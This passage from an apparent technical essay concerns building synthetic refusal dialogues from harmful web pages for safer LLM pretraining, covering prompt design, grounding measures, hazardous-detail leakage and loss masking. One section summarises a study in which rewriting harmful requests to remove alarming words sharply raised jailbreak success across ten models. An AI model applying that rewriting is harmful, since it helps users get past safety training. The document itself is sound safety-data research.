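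The main advantage of two calls is that the assistant can't reveal what it hasn't read. In a hotel-booking example from *SPADE* (2025), a study of synthetic dialogues, the model playing the booking system could see the user's goal and mentioned "6 people for 3 nights" before the user did. In a refusal, the same slip might produce "I can't help you fake [TYPE OF PROOF]" in reply to a user who never mentioned proof. This is worse than having the detail in the request, because a model trained on the dialogue would learn to volunteer it when speaking as the assistant.

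The second call also checks the first. If the request is "How do I connect a light sensor to a motor?", a model that sees only the request will probably answer it, which exposes the false alarm. A model told to refuse will look for a reason to do so. The generator in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) receives each prompt with a safe or unsafe label and a reference answer, so it doesn't have to judge whether the prompt is safe. That works when the labels are reliable, but scores from a web classifier are not.

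However, the second model may miss harm that is clear only from the source document, so the request has to make the harmful aim plain. For example, "Write a message telling the shop the box was empty" looks like an ordinary complaint unless the user admits that their headphones arrived.

*Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (De Baer, Doğruöz et al., 2025) is the most direct comparison of the two designs. It generated interviews from 100 summaries of people's work histories, using either one prompt for the whole interview or two models in conversation, where only the model playing the candidate saw the summary. A judge model then picked the interview from each pair that seemed less likely to be AI-written. With GPT-4o as the judge, interviews by Llama 3.3 70B won 62% of their comparisons when generated with two models and 9% when generated with one prompt.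 For GPT-4o's interviews, the figures were 49% and 18%.

The two-model interviews used six times as many tokens, because each new turn meant sending the whole conversation again. A refusal dialogue with one exchange avoids most of that cost. Take an invented source document of 1,000 tokens, a request of 40 and a refusal of 100, with 250 tokens of instructions for a single call or 150 for each of two:

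$$\text{one call: } 1{,}000 + 250 + 40 + 100 = 1{,}390$$

$$\text{two calls: } (1{,}000 + 150 + 40) + (150 + 40 + 100) = 1{,}480$$

The second design uses about 6% more tokens, since only the first call includes the source document.

Two calls don't guarantee that the reply fits the request. Gong and colleagues generated counselling dialogues with a single call and with two agents, then measured how well the counsellor's behaviour predicted the patient's next emotional state. The link was weaker in both kinds than in real conversations, and the two agents often seemed to follow a shared schedule instead of reacting to each other. Asking for responsiveness in a single-call prompt hardly helped. Detailed instructions moved the timing of the patient's recovery closer to that of real conversations, but the link between one turn and the next stayed weak. Three newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol,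 gave similar results.

A single request and reply should be much easier to generate than a counselling session with dozens of turns. Kim and Kim used Llama-3.3-70B to write reasons that name the requested act, and these gave the best results in their table. Still, the generator will probably follow the order of the parts more reliably than it matches the reason to the request.

### Which model writes the dialogues

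Maini and colleagues say only that they used "generative models" to write the refusal dialogues in RefuseWeb. Llama-3.1-8B is the obvious guess, because they used it for rephrasing and its instruction-tuned version for the moral education data. Sam and colleagues mention "a similar synthetic data pipeline", and the project page doesn't name a model either.

A prompt that suits one model can work poorly on another, which makes it harder to reuse. *SPADE* swapped prompts between GPT-3.5 and Llama 70B for 20 dialogues. With the prompt meant for Llama, GPT-3.5 made more formatting errors and sometimes stopped unexpectedly. With the prompt meant for GPT-3.5, Llama had fewer formatting problems but stuck rigidly to its goal.

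The evidence on how much the choice of model matters is mixed. In Gong and colleagues' single-call dialogues, the choice of model affected the conversation's emotional course far more than the target length or topic did. De Baer and colleagues found GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 about equally convincing as interview writers. *DialogueForge* found that larger models generally did better, but that fine-tuning substantially improved the smaller ones. For a web-sized corpus, it would be reasonable to have a strong model write a few thousand dialogues, then fine-tune a small model on them to write the rest.

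Nobody seems to know whether a model can learn to be safer than the generator that wrote its training data. Minder and colleagues think it should be possible but haven't tested it. But a cautious generator may decline to write the harmful request. To avoid this, the developer can make two calls, using a more permissive model for the request and a more careful one for the refusal.

### A revised prompt

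The two prompts below are the author's own, and nobody has tested them. The first goes to the model that writes the request, together with the part of the document that set its score:

> Below is a passage from a web page. Write a message that someone might send to an AI assistant to get help with the harmful act the passage promotes.
>
> 1. If the passage is harmless, or only reports or discusses harm, write UNSUITABLE and stop.
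> 2. Keep the aim, the kind of target and the setting. Make the harmful aim clear from the message alone.
> 3. Leave out methods, tools, amounts, timings and anything else a reader could learn from to carry out the act.
> 4. Leave out anything that identifies a real person. Refer to people by their role, such as "my landlord". Do not repeat slurs.
> 5. Write one to three sentences, the way people type to a chatbot.

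The second goes to a model that sees only the resulting message:

> Reply to the message below as an AI assistant.
>
> 1. If the message is harmless, write HARMLESS and stop.
> 2. If the sender may be in danger or thinking of self-harm, respond with concern and point them to people who can help. Skip instructions 3 and 4.
> 3. Otherwise, begin by naming the harmful act and saying who it would hurt. Then say that you won't help with it.
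> 4. Offer an alternative only if there is a legitimate need behind the request.
> 5. Do not mention any harmful method, tool or detail that is not in the message.
> 6. Write a single reply of at most 80 words.

| Change from the RefuseWeb prompt | Reason |
|---|---|
| Two calls | The refusal can't repeat details from a document that its writer hasn't seen. |
| UNSUITABLE and HARMLESS | The first word catches harmless pages, and the second catches harmless requests. |
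| No list of harm categories | The list leaves out self-harm and extremism, and may lead to stock requests for each category. |
| What to keep, as well as what to leave out | A ban on detail by itself gives vague requests. |
| A harmful aim that is clear from the message | The second model can't consult the source document. |
| Roles instead of names | A request about stalking can stay specific without personal data. |
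| The way people type to a chatbot | Real users seldom describe their own requests as unethical, and a generator might. |
| A separate rule for self-harm | A refusal is not an adequate answer to someone in danger. |
| The reason before the refusal | This avoids a fixed opening. |
| An alternative only for a legitimate need | A generator is likely to fill in every part it is given, with stock advice if necessary. |
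| One reply of at most 80 words | This prevents lectures and grateful users. |

For the headphones, the result would probably be close to the refusal in the opening section, but with the explanation of the fraud first.

These prompts would create a pattern of their own, because "I won't" would follow the reason in almost every dialogue. In Kim and Kim's experiments, using 15 wordings for the refusal statement undid part of the damage caused by a single fixed wording. A developer could do something similar by writing several versions of the second prompt, each placing and wording the refusal differently, and choosing one at random for each request.

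## How closely the request should follow the source document

Under the revised prompt, the request should keep the aim, target and setting of the source passage but none of its methods. This is a moderately close match, and a developer could choose a looser or closer one. The RefuseWeb prompt doesn't specify how closely the request should follow the source.

### Three degrees of grounding

A loosely grounded request shares only the topic of its source document. A closer one names the specific act that the document promotes, and the closest also repeats the document's wording and particulars. For the headphones post, a generator might write these (all invented):

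| Degree | Request |
|---|---|
| Topic | How do people get refunds for things they want to keep? |
| Act | My new headphones arrived today and they're fine. Write me a message telling the shop the box was empty, so I get the money back and keep them. |
| Wording | I ordered headphones from one of the big shops and it shows as delivered. I'll tell support the box was empty, and they'll ask for [TYPE OF PROOF]. Show me how to fake it. |

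The topic request could come from many other pages, or from none. It's also unclear whether an assistant should decline it, because a shop manager trying to stop refund fraud might ask the same thing. The assistant should clearly decline the act request, since the user admits that the headphones arrived. It should just as clearly decline the wording request, but that request reveals part of the scheme, and the user sounds like someone reading the post aloud.

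These are points on a scale. Even the act request reuses one phrase from the post ("the box was empty"), and this particular lie would be hard to describe without those words.

### Working backwards from a text to a request

*Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) worked backwards from a text to a request before *Safer-Instruct* did. Li, Yu and colleagues wanted a large set of instructions with good answers, without paying people to write them or copying a stronger model. They assumed that the web already holds many good answers that lack only a question. The term "backtranslation" comes from machine translation, where a model can complete a sentence pair by translating a human-written sentence back into the other language.

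"Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation" started with 3,200 human-written pairs of instructions and answers. It fine-tuned LLaMA, Meta's open language model, on these pairs in reverse order, so that the model learned to predict an instruction from an answer. This model then wrote an instruction for each of 502,000 passages from a web crawl. Another copy of LLaMA, fine-tuned on the same pairs in the normal order, rated each new pair out of five. Training on the best pairs produced an improved model, which rated all the new pairs again and gave 41,821 of them a score of at least 4.5.

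Without the rating step, the new pairs did not make the model better at following instructions, however many the team added. The 65-billion-parameter version that used the rating step won 84% of its comparisons against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, with GPT-4 as the judge. A LLaMA model of the same size trained on 1,000 hand-picked examples won 63%.

The instructions that passed were also much shorter, averaging 115 characters, compared with 352 for the whole set. The human-written ones averaged 148. This is only a hint, because the rating covered the answer as well as the instruction. But an instruction that tries to account for everything in a passage is probably not much like one a person would write.

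Shi, Chen and Zhao applied the same idea to harmful text in *Safer-Instruct*. They trained their backward model on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, so it learned from real requests. They then gave it hate speech, sexual stories, posts about self-harm, and tips from two Reddit forums for illegal and unethical advice. GPT-4 wrote the refusals. It also filtered out instructions it classified as safe to answer and refusals it rated as poor.

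| Source text | Instructions generated | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 5,004 | 3,274 | 65% |
| Illegal activities | 4,198 | 2,384 | 57% |
| Sexual content | 4,411 | 2,149 | 49% |
| Self-harm | 8,604 | 2,447 | 28% |

The low figure for self-harm makes sense because some of those posts came from forums where people describe being depressed or suicidal, and such posts often don't imply a harmful request. The loss in the illegal category is more surprising because those posts were tips from forums devoted to breaking rules, like the headphones post, yet more than 40% failed to produce a usable pair. One of the researchers checked 200 of the finished examples and judged 97% of the instructions valid.

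Shi and colleagues then trained Alpaca, an early chat model based on LLaMA, on part of this data. GPT-4 judged 86% of its answers safe, up from 40% before this training. Training Alpaca on the same amount of Anthropic's human-annotated data raised the share to 72%. A third of the test requests came from held-out *Safer-Instruct* data, which favoured the model trained on *Safer-Instruct*. On the other two thirds its lead was smaller, with about 92% of its answers judged safe compared with 84% for the other model.

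GPT-4 answered safely at least 99% of the time on the two established test sets, but only 60% of the time on the requests derived from harmful text, even though it had flagged those requests as unsafe during filtering. The gap between these rates is the best evidence that working from real harmful text finds requests that other methods miss.

Backtranslation and *Safer-Instruct* both keep the source text in the training data, the first as the good answer and the second as the bad answer, so a request that doesn't match its source makes a faulty example. A refusal dialogue leaves the source out, so if the generator ignores the headphones post and writes a request about stolen passwords, the refusal will still fit the request, and nobody reading the dialogue could tell that the request didn't match the post.

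### What close grounding offers and what it costs

The main attraction of basing requests on source documents is coverage of rare harms. Someone writing harmful requests from scratch will think of bombs, drugs and hacking long before empty headphone boxes. *Safer-Instruct* describes its approach as working bottom-up from examples, unlike methods that start from a small set of seed instructions or principles. But it also warns that the backward model may drift towards kinds of instruction common in its training data. A rare source document therefore doesn't guarantee a rare request, particularly if the prompt asks only for something on the same topic.

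Close grounding should also give more varied wording. Collections of harmful requests can be very repetitive. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found this in AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used test sets, by using embeddings to look for near-duplicates within each set. At a similarity threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests were near-duplicates. At a threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of its requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. If a pretraining corpus were this repetitive, many of its refusals would cover the same handful of situations.

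A generator that follows the document closely may write requests that no user would make. People who want help with a fraud don't usually summarise a forum post first. Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, have a good remedy for this in ordinary instruction data. They collected real questions and prompts from chat logs, search engines and forums, and turned about 18 million of them into templates with gaps for the details. A search model matches each document with suitable templates, and a small language model fills the gaps from the document. Each request therefore keeps the form of a real user's request and takes only its content from the page. They also chose templates so that the mix of simple and complex ones matched real chat logs.

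Models pretrained on these pairs scored higher on benchmarks of answer quality than models pretrained on the same number of tokens from the original documents. Patel and colleagues removed harmful queries before making the templates, which suited their purpose, but a developer who wanted refusals could build templates from the removed queries.

A request that follows the source closely can also copy its hazardous details. *MetaSynth* (2025), a method for generating varied synthetic documents, limits copying by having one model extract keywords from the seed document and giving only those keywords to the model that writes. For the headphones post, these might be "headphones", "refund", "delivered" and "empty box". They would probably be enough for the generator to write a request that names the act, and it couldn't copy sentences from the post because it would never see them. But it might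 misread the keywords and write an honest complaint about an empty box. That risk seems acceptable for the most dangerous pages, since a developer can discard an honest complaint.

### Alarming words

Besides the repetition, Golchin and Wetter object to the vocabulary of these test sets. The requests in AdvBench and HarmBench are full of "triggering cues", their term for words and phrases with obviously bad connotations. Some, like "steal", have these connotations on their own, while others, like "without getting caught", take them on in the context of a harmful request. Golchin and Wetter argue that people with real harmful aims seldom write like this.

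To see how much models depended on the cues, they had GPT-5.1 rewrite the requests to remove the cues but keep the harmful aim. They tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. The mean attack success rate rose from 3.9% to 87.5% on AdvBench and from 10.6% to 79.1% on HarmBench. A third test set, which they had not used to design the method, gave nearly the same result as AdvBench.

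The rewrites also changed other things about the requests, so vocabulary alone can't account for the whole increase. Still, the increase was very large and appeared in every model. Golchin and Wetter infer that developers' own safety training probably relies on similar cues. They didn't examine any of that training data, but the inference fits Kim and Kim's experiment, in which a model learned to connect refusal with the word "money".

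If every request in a set of refusal dialogues contains an alarming word, the model may learn to refuse the word. Close grounding can make this better or worse, depending on the source document. A thread of racial abuse is full of alarming words, and a request that repeats its wording will be too. The headphones post has none, because someone who commits refund fraud calls it getting free headphones. The category label "refund fraud" is more alarming than the post's wording, so staying close to the source would help avoid the problem.

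One of the SafeLM scorers was trained more on abusive text than on fraud guides, so the documents that reach the generator probably contain more alarming language than harmful writing in general does.

A generator can avoid the problem by making the harm clear through the facts of the request. The act request does this using only words that would fit in an ordinary complaint. A developer could ask for this style in a large share of the dialogues and keep some blunt requests, since some users are blunt.

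### Requests without a source document

The simplest alternative is to start from a list of harms. In *Refining Positive and Toxic Samples for Dual Safety Self-Alignment of LLMs* (2025), a language model splits broad safety categories into narrower topics and writes many instructions for each. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), the generator goes from a topic to a subtopic, then to an intention, and finally to a request in the voice of a particular kind of person. For political requests, the researchers also control style and length.

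Lists give the developer control. The developer can ask for 500 requests about fraud and 500 about stalking, and no source text can leak into them. But lists contain only the harms that a person or model came up with. This matters less than it did in 2023, since a strong current model asked for 1,000 kinds of consumer fraud would very likely include empty-box claims. Its list would still be a poor guide to how often people try each kind. A web crawl gives at least a rough idea of that, distorted by what people choose to post and what the scorer detects.

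In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the team behind the Qwen models chose requests according to gaps in a model's features. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a small number of active features out of many thousands. A feature often corresponds to something recognisable, such as the Chinese language or a certain kind of threat. The method has four steps:

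1. Run existing safety examples through the model and record which features they activate.
2. Have a judge model read a short description of each feature and pick out those relevant to safety.
3. For a relevant feature that no example activates, write a request from the description, along with trickier variants and a suitable response.
4. Keep the new example only if its request really does activate the feature.

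With a fixed budget of examples, this activated 99.74% of the target features. Sampling real safety data and generating safety requests at random both left large gaps. The team then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on general instructions plus 8,000 safety examples, of which 4,000 were real and 4,000 synthetic:

| Synthetic half | Complied with harmful requests | Refused harmless requests | Safety accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
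| Random | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| From missing features | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |

Real safety data gave an accuracy of 78.75% with 120,000 examples, fifteen times as many as the feature-driven data used. Accuracy here is the average of how often the model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones. The feature-driven data gave a higher accuracy, but all of the improvement came from harmless requests, and the model did slightly worse on harmful ones.

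This method also needs a trained model whose features the developer can inspect. The new model isn't trained yet at the start of pretraining, but the developer could use an earlier one trained on similar text. Its features might be more useful for choosing source documents than for replacing them. For example, if no existing dialogue activates a feature for insurance fraud, the developer could search the crawl for pages that activate it and convert those first.

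### Measuring grounding

The most direct measure is n-gram overlap, the share of the request's runs of $n$ words that also occur in the source document. *Newsroom* (2018), a dataset of news summaries, offers two refinements that work equally well for requests. A program goes through the request and marks the longest runs of words it shares with the source. If the request has $W$ words and the shared runs have lengths $f_1, f_2, \dots$, then

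$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{W}\sum_i f_i \qquad\qquad \text{density} = \frac{1}{W}\sum_i f_i^2$$

Coverage is the share of the request's words that lie in a run of words shared with the source document. Density squares the length of each run, so one long copied phrase counts for much more than several scattered words.

The wording request has 32 words, counting the placeholder as one. It shares two runs of six words with the headphones post ("from one of the big shops" and "tell support the box was empty"), two runs of four, and two single words:

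$$\text{coverage} = \frac{6+6+4+4+1+1}{32} = 0.69$$

$$\text{density} = \frac{36+36+16+16+1+1}{32} = 3.3$$

The same calculation for all three requests gives:

| Request | Words | Four-word runs shared | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 11 | 0 of 8 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Act | 28 | 1 of 25 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Wording | 32 | 8 of 29 | 0.69 | 3.3 |

Coverage is rather high for the act request because words like "the" and "so" occur almost everywhere. Density distinguishes more clearly between copying the post and naming the act. Overlap is a good test for too much grounding, but it's useless for detecting too little because a well-grounded request can also have low density. For example, "Help me pretend my parcel had nothing in it" names the same act as the post but shares hardly any words with it.

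Embedding similarity can recognise a paraphrase. If $u$ is the embedding of the request and $v$ that of the source document, their similarity is usually the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

It is hard to know what counts as a high similarity score. Patel and colleagues matched documents with templates using a cutoff of 0.865, but they chose it by hand for an embedding model they had tuned themselves, so it won't apply to other models. Golchin and Wetter note that there is no accepted threshold, which is why they used the mathematics problems as a baseline. Similarity also depends heavily on the general subject, so a topic request may well score about as high as an act request.

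A more informative test is whether a request is closer to its own source than to other documents. Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2022) used this test in *Promptagator* to filter search queries they had generated from documents to train a search engine. They kept a query only if an early version of the engine ranked its source document first. Most of the discarded queries either were so general that they matched many documents or mentioned things that weren't in the source. Filtering improved search results on 8 of 11 datasets, and by an average of 2.5 points across all 11, but it also discarded some good queries. Dai and colleagues think it may have hurt results on the smallest datasets because the engine overfitted to the remaining queries.

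A judge model can test how closely a request follows its source document. It receives the request and five documents in random order, and picks the one the request came from. Ranking the source against a whole web crawl would be too strict for refusal dialogues, because a crawl may contain dozens of posts about the same trick.

Some of its correct answers will be lucky guesses. Let $a$ be the share of requests for which the judge picks the right document, $k$ the number of candidates, and $g$ the share for which it really recognises the source. If it guesses at random the rest of the time, then

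$$a = g + \frac{1-g}{k}, \quad\text{so}\quad g = \frac{a - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

Suppose the judge is right 68% of the time (an invented figure) with five candidates. Then $g = (0.68 - 0.20)/0.80 = 0.60$, so about 60% of the requests can be traced to their source.

The wrong candidates determine what the test measures. If they are about hate speech and malware, the judge can match even the topic request to the headphones post. If they are about other kinds of refund fraud, the request has to identify the specific act. A developer can therefore run the test once with each set. A request that fails against unrelated documents isn't grounded in the source, and one that passes only against unrelated documents shares just the source's topic. A request that passes both times at least names the act, and its density will show whether it also copies the wording.

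### What nobody has tested

No published experiment seems to vary only how closely the request follows the source document. *Safer-Instruct* comes closest for safety data, but its data differed from the human-annotated data in who wrote the requests, what they were about and how the responses were made. In the matched comparison in *Qwen-Scope*, neither set of synthetic requests came from source documents. For ordinary pretraining, *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that text rephrased from real web pages substantially outperformed other public synthetic datasets, but those datasets differ in many ways and the comparison doesn't concern refusals.

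The experiment would be fairly simple to set up. For each source document, one generator writes a topic request, an act request and a wording request. Another model sees only the request and writes a refusal under a fixed length limit. The developer then trains three copies of a small model, each on a different kind of request, and tests them on harms that were in the source documents, harms that weren't, and requests with and without alarming words. Adding the dialogues only in midtraining would keep the cost down.

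Many of the topic requests deserve an answer, so a model trained on refusals of them might do badly because it had learned to refuse reasonable questions, not because loose grounding is bad in itself. Using only the documents for which all three requests are clearly harmful would remove this problem, but it would also exclude many documents. The share excluded would be worth reporting because it would show how often the topic alone doesn't justify a refusal.

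## Hazardous detail left in the dialogues

The density measure can flag long phrases copied from the source document into a request, but dangerous material can also appear in the assistant's turn and in texts later made from the dialogue.

### Where the detail can sit

All the text in this table is invented:

| Place | Example | How it gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The shop wants [TYPE OF PROOF]. Show me how to fake it. | The generator copies it from the source document. |
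| Explanation of harm | I can't help with that. It's fraud, and shops look for it by checking [DETAIL]. | The prompt asks for an educational refusal, and details make an explanation more informative. |
| Alternative | You could claim [SMALLER LIE] instead, which would cost the shop less. | The generator tries to meet the user's aim in a milder way. |
| Moral education article | People who do this usually [FIRST STEP] and then [SECOND STEP]. It may feel harmless, but the shop pays for it. | The generator has to fill a whole article from a short dialogue. |

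Even if a second model writes the reply without access to the source document, it can add details from its own training, since a model trained on a wide range of text has learned a lot about fraud.

The articles have the same problem. For their moral education data, Maini and colleagues gave the generator the finished dialogue without the source document. They instructed it to focus on the ethical principle instead of the particular exchange, which should remove much of the detail in the request. But they also instructed it to use the headings and structure of a web article, and a refusal with two sentences of reasons doesn't provide enough material for one. The generator has to supply the rest, and a section on how the scam works would look natural on a consumer advice site. Such an article contains no refusal, so the model would learn the steps from an ordinary informative page, much as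 it would have from the original post.

The rephrasing prompts require every sentence to be safe in isolation, but the RefuseWeb and moral education prompts do not. The rule would work unchanged for the explanation, the alternative and the article, and all three of those examples in the table would break it.

### Instructions, abuse and personal data

The right way to remove a hazard depends on what makes it harmful. Dangerous instructions are harmful because of their meaning, so paraphrasing them doesn't remove the hazard. They can also be spread over several sentences that each look harmless on their own.

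Abusive language is harmful mostly because of its wording. The request "Write a post telling [GROUP] they don't belong in this town" keeps the aim of an abusive thread but none of its slurs, and the assistant has just as good a reason to decline it.

Personal data is harmful because it can be used to find a real person. Deleting the name may not be enough, since "the only vet in [VILLAGE]" identifies somebody just as well. A dialogue can also do harm that its source document didn't. If a local news page mentions [NAME] and the generator writes a request to find out where [NAME] lives, the training data depicts a real person as a stalker's target.

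The harm from missing one case varies too. One slur in a million dialogues makes almost no difference to a model whose other training data contains slurs. One leaked address can harm the person who lives there, even if every other dialogue is clean. The harm from leaked instructions depends on how easily people can find them elsewhere. The empty-box trick will probably be in the training data anyway, on some page that the scorers missed, but a rarely published step in making a weapon may appear in only a handful of documents.

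### Training on the request

Ordinary pretraining trains the model on every token, so the model learns to write the user's request as well as the assistant's refusal. Sam and colleagues describe the SafeLM interventions as ordinary text that the model predicts, with no change to the training loss. Maini and colleagues mention no exception for the user's turn.

Take an invented dialogue of 250 tokens, of which the request takes up 60. If every token counts once, the share of the training signal that falls on the request is

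$$\frac{60}{250} = 24\%$$

The share of the loss could be larger, because refusals are more predictable than requests. Suppose the model's average loss is 3.0 on each token of the request and 1.5 on each of the other tokens (also invented). Then the request accounts for

$$\frac{60 \times 3.0}{60 \times 3.0 + 190 \times 1.5} = \frac{180}{465} \approx 39\%$$

This share would grow during training if the refusals all followed one pattern, because the model would soon predict them almost perfectly and learn little more from them.

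The refusal can't undo what the model learns from the request. The model predicts each token only from the tokens before it, so the refusal isn't in its context when it learns to predict the request. A request that contains two steps of a method can therefore teach those steps much as a web page would.

If a request states only the aim, the damage is small. The model learns to produce requests like "Write me a message telling the shop the box was empty", which anyone planning this fraud could write without help. But in many dialogues, RefuseWeb replaces "User" and "Assistant" with personal names and occupations. The model may learn to write harmful requests in the voice of a teacher or a student, not only as a chatbot user.

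### What phrase counts can show

Maini and colleagues propose that every pretraining dataset should come with a Data Safety Report Card. The card shows the distribution of safety scores in a sample of the data and the frequency of certain harmful phrases per million tokens. The phrases fall into 14 categories, such as violent crime, privacy, hate and elections, with about fifty phrases in each. A search tool called Infini-gram counts them across the corpus.

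The counts were lower in parts of the data with lower safety scores, and significantly lower in the rephrased data than in the original FineWeb documents. The researchers didn't expect the counts to reach zero, because a text that explains a harm has to mention it. They draw no conclusion about the refusal dialogues from these counts, so the counts are not evidence that RefuseWeb is free of hazardous detail.

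Running the same search on the dialogues wouldn't show whether they still contain hazardous detail either. The headphones post explains how to commit fraud but contains none of the listed phrases. Converting it into a good refusal that calls the plan a "fraudulent scheme" would raise the count from zero to one while removing nearly all the danger.

The lists for the other types of hazard have similar problems. The privacy list includes "home address" and "credit card number", which appear in many shops' privacy policies but may not appear on a page of leaked addresses. The hate list consists mostly of terms for discussing hatred, such as "hate speech" and "derogatory term", and contains hardly any actual abuse. The self-harm list includes "suicide hotline", but also "give up" and "do it yourself", so it would match many pages about home repairs.

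Harmful writing can also avoid obvious phrases. Mendu and colleagues found that explicit pornography dominates the toxic content of Common Crawl, while sexual harm in FineWeb tends to be subtler, such as racy descriptions of people. A list of explicit phrases is likely to miss much of this subtler material.

Counting per million tokens also distorts the comparison when the texts differ in length. If, in an invented example, a 1,000-token source document and a 250-token dialogue each contain one listed phrase, the document has a rate of 1,000 per million tokens and the dialogue has a rate of 4,000. Rephrasing can instead lower the rate even if every phrase survives, because added explanations make the text longer. Some of the reported drop could have come from this.

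Phrase counts are still useful for comparing large batches of similar text. If one batch of dialogues has ten times as many weapons phrases as the others, somebody should read a sample of it.

### Removing detail before training

The easiest remedy is to have the generator state the goal without the steps. The revised prompt for requests already includes this instruction, which adds only a few words. But this relies on the generator to identify what is hazardous while also writing a realistic request.

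A second pass gives a model only the job of finding and removing details. This is an untested prompt for it:

> Below are a harmful request to an AI assistant and the assistant's refusal.
>
> 1. Find every method, tool, amount, timing or order of steps that would help someone carry out the act. Check the refusal as carefully as the request.
> 2. Find every slur, and anything that could identify a real person.
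> 3. Rewrite both turns without these details. Keep the aim, the kind of target and the setting.
> 4. Fill any gaps with ordinary words. Do not leave brackets, blanks or phrases like "a certain method".
> 5. If the aim alone would teach a reader something dangerous, write REMOVE and stop.
> 6. Write only the new request and the new refusal.

A good version of the request about faking [TYPE OF PROOF] would be, "My headphones arrived, but I want the shop to refund me anyway. Help me convince them the box was empty." This example, which is also invented, still gives the assistant something specific to decline.

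The cleaning pass has to cover both the request and the refusal, because a refusal that mentions proof makes no sense if the pass removes the proof from the request. A developer who generates the two turns in separate calls could instead clean the request before the second model sees it, then check only the reply for new details.

The rule about brackets matters because if refusals always follow requests with bracketed gaps, the model can learn to treat the gaps as the reason to refuse. Real users' requests don't contain these gaps.

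The second pass should use a different model from the first. Suppose the generator leaves hazardous detail in 10% of its dialogues and the second pass cleans up 90% of those. If the two models' mistakes are independent, 1% of the dialogues still contain a hazard, or 10,000 in a set of a million. If the same model does both jobs, more hazards will probably remain, since a model that missed a hazard when writing a dialogue may miss it again when revising.

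A model used only to remove details may remove too much, as the early rephrasing prompts did. Measuring grounding before and after the pass would show whether this happened.

### Scoring the finished dialogues

The scorers that selected the source documents can also score the finished dialogues, but Maini and colleagues don't clearly describe doing this. They mention scores for the entries in the moral education data, though they seem to mean the scores of the original documents.

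A good refusal dialogue contains a harmful request, so a low score for the whole dialogue is the wrong target. The assistant's turn usually won't score 0 either. Under the rubric, a brief mention of a crime scores 3, so a sound refusal to help with fraud can reasonably score 3. A reply that scores 4 or 5 needs a closer look because it may describe the crime in detail.

The score of the request is less useful, since a request can be alarming without containing any method. A judge model can instead check whether the request would teach someone who already knows what the act is anything that would help them commit it. The request to write a message about an empty box would not, but the one about faked proof would, because it reveals what the shop will ask for.

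A simpler check for personal data is a program that flags any number, email address or capitalised name that appears in both the dialogue and its source document. It would find a copied address even if the page never uses the words "home address". It would also flag brands and cities, but losing some of those dialogues would do little harm. It would miss personal details that the generator reproduces from its own training data, so the prompt still has to forbid them.

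### Masking the request

Loss masking leaves the request in the text but stops the model from training on it. The model reads the request and learns only to predict the reply. If $m_j$ is 0 for the tokens of the request and 1 for all the others, the training objective from the opening section becomes

$$\sum_j m_j \log \pi_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j})$$

In the invented dialogue, masking the user's turn removes the request's 60 tokens from the sum and leaves the other 190. Developers often do this during fine-tuning. It is easy with refusal dialogues because the program that joins the two turns can pass the starting position of each to the training code.

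In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) tested masking on web text, where a classifier had to find the risky sentences. They took OLMo 1B, an open model with rigorously filtered training data, and repeated the last 4 billion tokens of its pretraining with about 212 million tokens from toxic Reddit documents mixed in. In one version, they masked every sentence that the classifier rated possibly or definitely toxic. In another, they used an unlikelihood loss to penalise the model for giving the definitely toxic sentences a high probability.

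Both versions wrote less toxic text than a model trained on the same documents in the ordinary way. Their internal activity also differed more clearly between toxic and harmless comments. This is the best evidence for masking the request, because it suggests a model can learn to recognise abuse without being trained to write it.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on facts about made-up authors and applied the two methods to the authors' names:

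| Training | Answers containing an author's name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Names masked | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| Unlikelihood loss on names | 1.5% | 22.3% |

The untrained model often used names because it copied them from the questions. The model with masked names seldom wrote a name, but it had still learned which facts belonged to which author. A developer would want this result for copyrighted characters, which the researchers had in mind. It is a risk for personal data, because if the developer masks somebody's name but trains the model on their address, the model may give the address to anyone who supplies the name.

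The unlikelihood loss is a poor choice for requests. It made the model somewhat worse at predicting harmless Reddit text than masking did. Most of the words in a well-written harmful request are also harmless, so penalising the model for them would make it less likely to write ordinary English.

Removing dangerous tokens from the text is a stronger alternative to masking them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared the two methods on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They used a classifier to find the medical tokens in the corpus, then either masked them or replaced each one with a special marker so that the model never saw it. The largest model trained with replaced tokens needed roughly four times as much fine-tuning data as the masked one to regain the medical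 ability of a model trained on unfiltered data.

They also trained these models to refuse medical questions. The model with replaced tokens refused about twice as often as one pretrained on unfiltered text, and the masked model refused slightly less often than the unfiltered one. Neither started refusing ordinary instructions. Rathi and Radford suggest that replacement made refusing easier because the model only had to distinguish tokens it had trained on from tokens it hadn't.

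Copying this method inside refusal dialogues would be a mistake. In that experiment, the marker appeared throughout an ordinary corpus. If it appeared only in requests that an assistant declines, the model could learn to refuse requests because they contain the marker, just as it could with brackets. Removing dangerous tokens from the rest of the corpus avoids this problem.

Masking can't be used on the explanation, the alternative or the articles, because the model has to train on those. It also leaves the requests in the dataset as plain text, so anyone who downloads published dialogues can read them and train on them. Nobody seems to have tested masking on refusal dialogues in pretraining, and Wang and colleagues didn't train a model from scratch or measure its resistance to jailbreaks. Masking the request is still worth doing, since it takes little effort and gives up only a small part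 of the training signal, but the developer should remove the hazardous detail first and treat the mask as a backup.

### Leaving out the most dangerous subjects

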